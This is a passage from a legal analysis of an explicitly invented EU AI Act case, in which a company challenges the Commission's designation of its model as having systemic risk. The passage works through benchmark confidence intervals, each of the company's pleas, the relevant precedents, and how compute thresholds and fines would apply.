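| Test | Company's model | Leading model | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 90% | 2 | −4.1 to 8.1 |
| Science | 84% | 86% | 2 | −5.0 to 9.0 |
| Programming | 79% | 82% | 3 | −4.8 to 10.8 |
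| Software security | 71% | 78% | 7 | −1.5 to 15.5 |
| Long tasks with tools | 52% | 67% | 15 | 5.5 to 24.5 |

The Commission counts a test as a match unless the gap is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero. It therefore finds matches on four of the five tests and concludes that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The decision also records that 12,400 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

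### What one benchmark proves

On the software security test, the company's model answered 142 of 200 questions correctly and the leading model answered 156, a gap of seven percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.71 × 0.29/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200), or about 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.5 points on either side of the gap, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 15.5 points.

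The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown that the models differ. The Commission treats this as proof that they match, but the interval also includes a gap of 15 points. Under the Commission's rule, a less precise test makes a match easier to find. With only 50 questions, the margin would be about 17 points, and a model 15 points behind the leader would count as its equal.

To show a match, the Commission would first have to set the largest gap that is too small to matter, and then show that the true gap is probably no larger. Suppose it chose five points. If the judges knew nothing else about the two models, the chance that the true gap is five points or less would be about one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in *CK Telecoms*. If the Commission could justify a limit of ten points, the chance would be about three in four. Without other evidence,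 the Commission would meet the standard only if it could justify counting a gap of more than seven points as a match.

The company hasn't proved a gap either. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference of seven points or more, in either direction, about one time in nine. With the same percentages, a test of about 300 questions would have been just large enough to exclude a difference of zero.

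The answers to individual questions might also settle the point. The interval excludes zero if no more than 50 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two models, for example 32 by only the leading model and 18 by only the company's model. A company cannot make this argument if it sees only the total scores.

### The pleas about capability

The company brings ten pleas (separate grounds of challenge). The first concerns the meaning of "match", which the judges decide for themselves, as in *CK Telecoms*. The company argues that a model must equal the leading models in every important field. The Commission answers that Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence rather than equality, and that "most advanced models" is plural, so a model need not equal the best one.

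Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. That would not lead the judges to adopt a company's definition, but they would have few neutral ones to choose from. They would probably reject both the requirement of equality in every field, because the Act doesn't contain it, and the Commission's rule, because whether two models match cannot depend on how many questions the evaluators asked. If the judges treated the rule as a technical choice, it would still be hard to defend under *Tetra Laval*, because a failure to find a difference cannot support a finding of equivalence.

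The Commission might then argue in court that the model clearly matches the fifth-best model on the market. The decision contained no such comparison, and after *Intel* the Commission could not add one.

#### Scores and test conditions

Suppose the transcripts show that the grading software accepted four wrong answers from the company's model on the security test. Correcting the grades lowers the model's score from 71% to 69%, widens the gap to nine points and changes the interval to 0.4 to 17.6. Under the Commission's own rule, the gap is then significant and the test no longer counts as a match. The judges fully review such facts, as they did with HP's missing months in *Intel*, and would accept the correction. The Commission's best answer is that three matches out of five are still a majority, so this plea would probably not be enough by itself.

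The company also discovers that the evaluators gave its model five attempts at each programming problem, while the leading model's score came from one attempt. With one attempt, the company's model solves 68%, leaving a gap of 14 points. The Commission would say that repeated attempts show what a model can really do. That would be a good answer to a complaint that customers normally make only one attempt, because the AI Act, unlike the law in *Dyson*, does not require tests to reflect normal use, but it would not explain why the two models were tested under different conditions.

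The Commission would also struggle to argue that it lacked the means to run a fair comparison. When it evaluates a model, it can request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, under rules it adopted in 2026. Even if those powers do not cover testing for classification alone, evaluators could have run both models through their public versions. The company would probably win this plea. Together with the grading mistakes, that would reduce the matches from four to two.

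#### Omitted factors

Annex XIII requires the Commission to take training compute into account, but the decision mentions the 6 × 10^24 operations only when describing the model. The company relies on the titanium dioxide case, where the expert committee had mentioned clumping but ignored it in the calculation. The company had also sent the Commission its model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This loss was much worse than those of the leading laboratories' models.

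The Commission can fairly say that neither number is a good guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

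Losses are also hard to compare between companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. A company can also manipulate the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

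These are good reasons for giving compute and loss little weight, but the Commission did not put them in its decision. The judges would probably excuse its failure to discuss loss, which Annex XIII does not mention. Leaving out compute is harder to excuse, because the legislators listed it in the annex and the model's low figure weighed against designation. The court might or might not annul the decision for this omission, since the Commission could argue that a low compute figure would not have changed its conclusion about a model with high scores.

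#### Weights

The company argues that long tasks matter most and should count for half the overall score. That weighting would put its model about nine points behind the leading model. With equal weights the average gap is 5.8 points, and without the long tasks it is 3.5.

There is no neutral scale for deciding which figure is right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one degree is always the same amount of heat. Five points on a mathematics test and five on a security test may therefore represent very different amounts of ability. A combined index would not remove the problem. Epoch AI, which published *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 on its capability index, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, so two models a few points apart could easily be in the wrong order.

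Under *AIUFFASS*, the judges would leave the weights to the Commission unless its choice was implausible, and equal weights are not implausible. The company should use equal weights too. Across all five tests as the Commission reported them, the average gap is 5.8 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 9.3, which excludes zero. Four of the gaps are not significant individually, but the combined results show that the company's model is behind, which the Commission concealed by counting the tests one at a time.

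### The pleas about procedure and burden

The company next argues that the Commission needed a delegated act before it could compare benchmarks, citing the *TikTok* fee judgment. It can also quote the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which state that the methods for evaluating high-impact capabilities "are to be further specified by the Commission through adoption of delegated acts".

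But that passage concerns point (a) of Article 51(1), and the Commission designated this model under point (b) and Annex XIII. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also supports the Commission's position. It restates the Commission's power to adopt a delegated act on benchmarks but sets no deadline for doing so, while it requires a delegated act on certain high-risk systems by 2 August 2027. If designations had to wait for the benchmarks act, the legislators would probably have set a date for it. The plea would probably fail here because the Commission explained its method in a decision about one model.

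#### Reasons and the right to be heard

The decision gives all the scores and the counting rule but withholds the leading model's individual answers as confidential. The company says these reasons are inadequate. Judges review the adequacy of reasons fully and can raise the issue on their own initiative, but they ask only whether the reasons are clear and complete enough, not whether they are correct.

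A developer may want to withhold much of the evidence about its models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A designation that contained only conclusions would probably breach the duty to give reasons under *Technische Universität München*. The Commission's decision would be much safer if it described each item it withheld, as METR did, and explained how the item affected the result. In the invented case, the reasons are probably adequate because the company can see the basis for the conclusion and challenge it.

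The company's plea about the hearing is more promising. The Commission gave the company ten working days to comment on the five scores but did not disclose how many attempts each model had. The Commission's guidelines do not describe a hearing before a designation, but the right to be heard applies anyway. The company can say specifically what it would have told the Commission if it had known about the five attempts, as the courts normally require. It would probably win this plea, although the Commission could fix the defect fairly quickly.

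#### Experts and the alert

One of the six evaluators had worked for the leading model's developer until 14 months before the tests. The company cites *D & A Pharma* to argue that this past job raises a legitimate doubt about impartiality. The Commission answers that the evaluator declared the job, had no remaining financial interest and graded only the mathematics test, which has objectively correct answers. The plea would probably fail on those facts. It would be much stronger if the evaluator still held shares in the developer.

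The company also finds a technical flaw in the alert. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts under point (a) of Article 90(1), which covers models that pose a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The panel instead reported, under point (b), that the model seemed to meet the conditions for the class. This should make no difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, without an alert.

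#### Disproportionality

Finally, the company objects that the duties in Article 55 will cost it €3 million a year, or 15% of its turnover. This plea would almost certainly fail. Where an authority has broad discretion, judges ask only whether its measure is manifestly inappropriate, as they did in *Pfizer*. The Commission answers that the model stays on the market and that the company can request reassessment after six months. In the recent Digital Omnibus, the European Union also simplified documentation for small companies that supply high-risk AI systems but left the classification of models unchanged.

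| Plea | Level of review | Closest precedent | Commission's best answer | Likely result (a judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning of "match" | Full, as a question of law | *CK Telecoms* | Equivalent does not mean equal | Probably succeeds against the counting rule |
| Inaccurate scores | Full, as a question of fact | *Intel* | The mistake affects one test | Mistake proved, but not enough alone |
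| Unsuitable test conditions | Full on what a test must measure, lighter on how | *Dyson* | Repeated attempts reveal capability | Probably succeeds because conditions were unequal |
| Omitted factors | Whether the Commission considered them | Titanium dioxide | Compute reveals little about this model | Uncertain |
| Weighting of benchmarks | Manifest error | *AIUFFASS* | Annex XIII sets no weights | Probably fails |
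| Method in the wrong instrument | Full, as a question of law | *TikTok* | The method applies to one model | Probably fails |
| Inadequate reasons | Full on clarity and completeness | *Technische Universität München* | The scores and method are in the decision | Probably fails |
| No proper hearing | Full | *Technische Universität München* | The company saw the scores | Probably succeeds |
| Partial experts | Whether a legitimate doubt exists | *D & A Pharma* | The link was declared and had ended | Probably fails |
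| Disproportionality | Manifestly inappropriate measure | *Pfizer* | The model stays on the market | Almost certainly fails |

### Winning on the benchmarks and losing the case

Even if the company won every argument about the benchmarks, it could still lose the case. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, so the Commission can base one designation on both grounds. When each ground would be enough alone, the courts normally annul the decision only if both fail.

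In *General Electric v Commission* (T-210/01, 2005), the Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's prohibition of the merger between General Electric and Honeywell, despite finding serious errors in some of the Commission's reasons. The flawed reasons included its predictions about how the merged firm would use its strength in one market to gain ground in others. The court upheld the prohibition because the findings about products that both companies made, such as certain jet engines, were sufficient to support it.

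In the invented case, the company shows that 1,900 of the 12,400 business users are established outside the EU. The remaining 10,500 still exceed the 10,000-user threshold for presuming a high impact on the internal market under Annex XIII, so the Commission's mistake about the users would not change the outcome.

If the benchmark evidence fails, whether the court annuls the designation depends on the reasons the Commission gave. If the Commission found that the model had an equivalent impact and that this alone justified designation, the company must also successfully challenge that finding. If the Commission listed the business users as one factor in an overall assessment, the court should annul the designation, because the Commission never decided that reach was enough and the judges cannot decide that for the first time. The invented decision concludes only that the model has equivalent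 capabilities, so the company is in the second, better position.

A decision that did rely on impact would raise the difficult legal question of whether impact alone can support a designation. Point (b) requires an impact equivalent to what point (a) sets out, but point (a) refers only to capabilities. The company could add that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so popularity alone cannot create it. But that reading would give the words "or an impact" no effect, and courts avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant, so they would probably accept a designation based on impact alone.

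The company would do better to argue that 10,500 users do not show an *equivalent* impact. The Annex presumes a high impact under one of seven criteria and does not say that this settles the overall assessment. If each of the leading models has several hundred thousand business users in the EU, the Commission would need to explain why 10,500 is comparable. The user count would be a weak second ground on its own, but considerably stronger if combined with evidence that hospitals or banks depended on the model.

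In practice, the company must use its application to challenge every ground for the Commission's finding, even one that looks like an afterthought, because it may be too late to add a plea once the Commission describes that ground as sufficient on its own to support the finding.

### Changing one fact

#### Compute above the threshold

Suppose that in September 2027, while the case is pending, the company trains the model further with reinforcement learning. This takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations and raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The retrained model still counts as the same model, and the European Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. The company must therefore notify the Commission, and the compute presumption now applies.

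The inconclusive security test did not prove a match when the Commission had the burden of proof. The company now has that burden, and the test does not prove a gap either, so the result now favours the Commission. To prove a gap, the company would need the combined result from all five tests or a larger test of the retrained model.

The company could still win its case against the June designation, but the model would stay in the class because of its compute, so a win would affect only the period from June to September. Under the guidelines, duties from an Article 52(4) designation begin when the provider learns of the decision, while duties under point (a) begin as soon as the model meets the condition.

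The outcome would be different if the Commission merely believed the model had passed the threshold. Suppose an outside analyst estimated 1.2 × 10^25 operations from the number of chips, while the company's logs show 6 × 10^24. The logs would be far better evidence than the estimate. If the Commission could not find a flaw in the logs, the judges would probably find that the presumption did not apply.

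#### A fine in the same decision

Suppose the model stays at 6 × 10^24 operations, and the Commission also fines the company for breaching its Article 55 duties during the year before the designation. An Article 52(4) designation cannot support this fine, because the duties it triggers begin only when the provider learns of it. The Commission would have to find that the model had belonged to the class all along under point (a).

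Doubt would then benefit the company, as in *Intel*, so the Commission would lose if it did not prove the match. It would also have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which would be difficult when the Commission's own evaluators needed two months of testing to reach a conclusion that their figures do not support.

A fine for failing to notify the European Commission of the model would be even harder to defend. The Commission states in its guidelines that until it adopts a delegated act, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The company's model is below the general threshold and is not a modified version of another company's frontier model, so the Commission would be punishing the company for following the guidelines.

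The company could be fined up to €15 million, even though three per cent of its turnover is only €600,000, because Article 101 sets the maximum at the higher of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus extended to small mid-cap companies a rule that applies the lower figure, but that rule covers only fines under Article 99, which do not concern model providers' duties. The judges could reduce the fine even if they upheld the classification.

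If the Commission instead fined the company for ignoring its duties after June 2027, the fine would depend on the designation. Annulling the designation would remove the basis for the fine, provided the company had challenged both decisions in time.

#### A newer frontier model

In the last variation, another laboratory releases a model in November 2027 that scores 91% on the security test. The gap grows from seven points to 20, and the new interval of about 12.6 to 27.4 is well above zero. The release comes too late to help annul the June decision. If the company sued in mid-August and the case took the recent average of 18.9 months, judgment would come around March 2029.

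Reassessment is faster, since the company can request it from 1 December 2027. But one better model may not change which models are "the most advanced". If the earlier leader is still second in the world, the Commission can argue that the company's model should be compared with both. The company's argument becomes much stronger once several models have moved ahead.

The reassessment under Article 52(5) uses all the criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's reach. If the company's business users have risen from 10,500 to 30,000, the Commission might maintain the designation because of the model's impact, even though its relative capability has fallen.

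The new model would have helped the company more in court if it had been released on 11 May 2027, three weeks before the decision. It would then have been one of the facts at the time of the decision, which did not mention it. The Commission would answer that it could never finish testing without a cut-off date. The judges would probably accept a reasonable cut-off if the Commission had checked whether later releases changed the comparison. If it had not checked, the company would have a good argument that the Commission had omitted a relevant factor.

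This situation could arise often. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Cotra and Denain calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes about seven weeks. Their figures cover only one company's models and the first stage of training, so they do not show that capabilities are improving seven times faster. But they suggest that reference scores from March could be out of date by the time the Commission adopts a decision in June.
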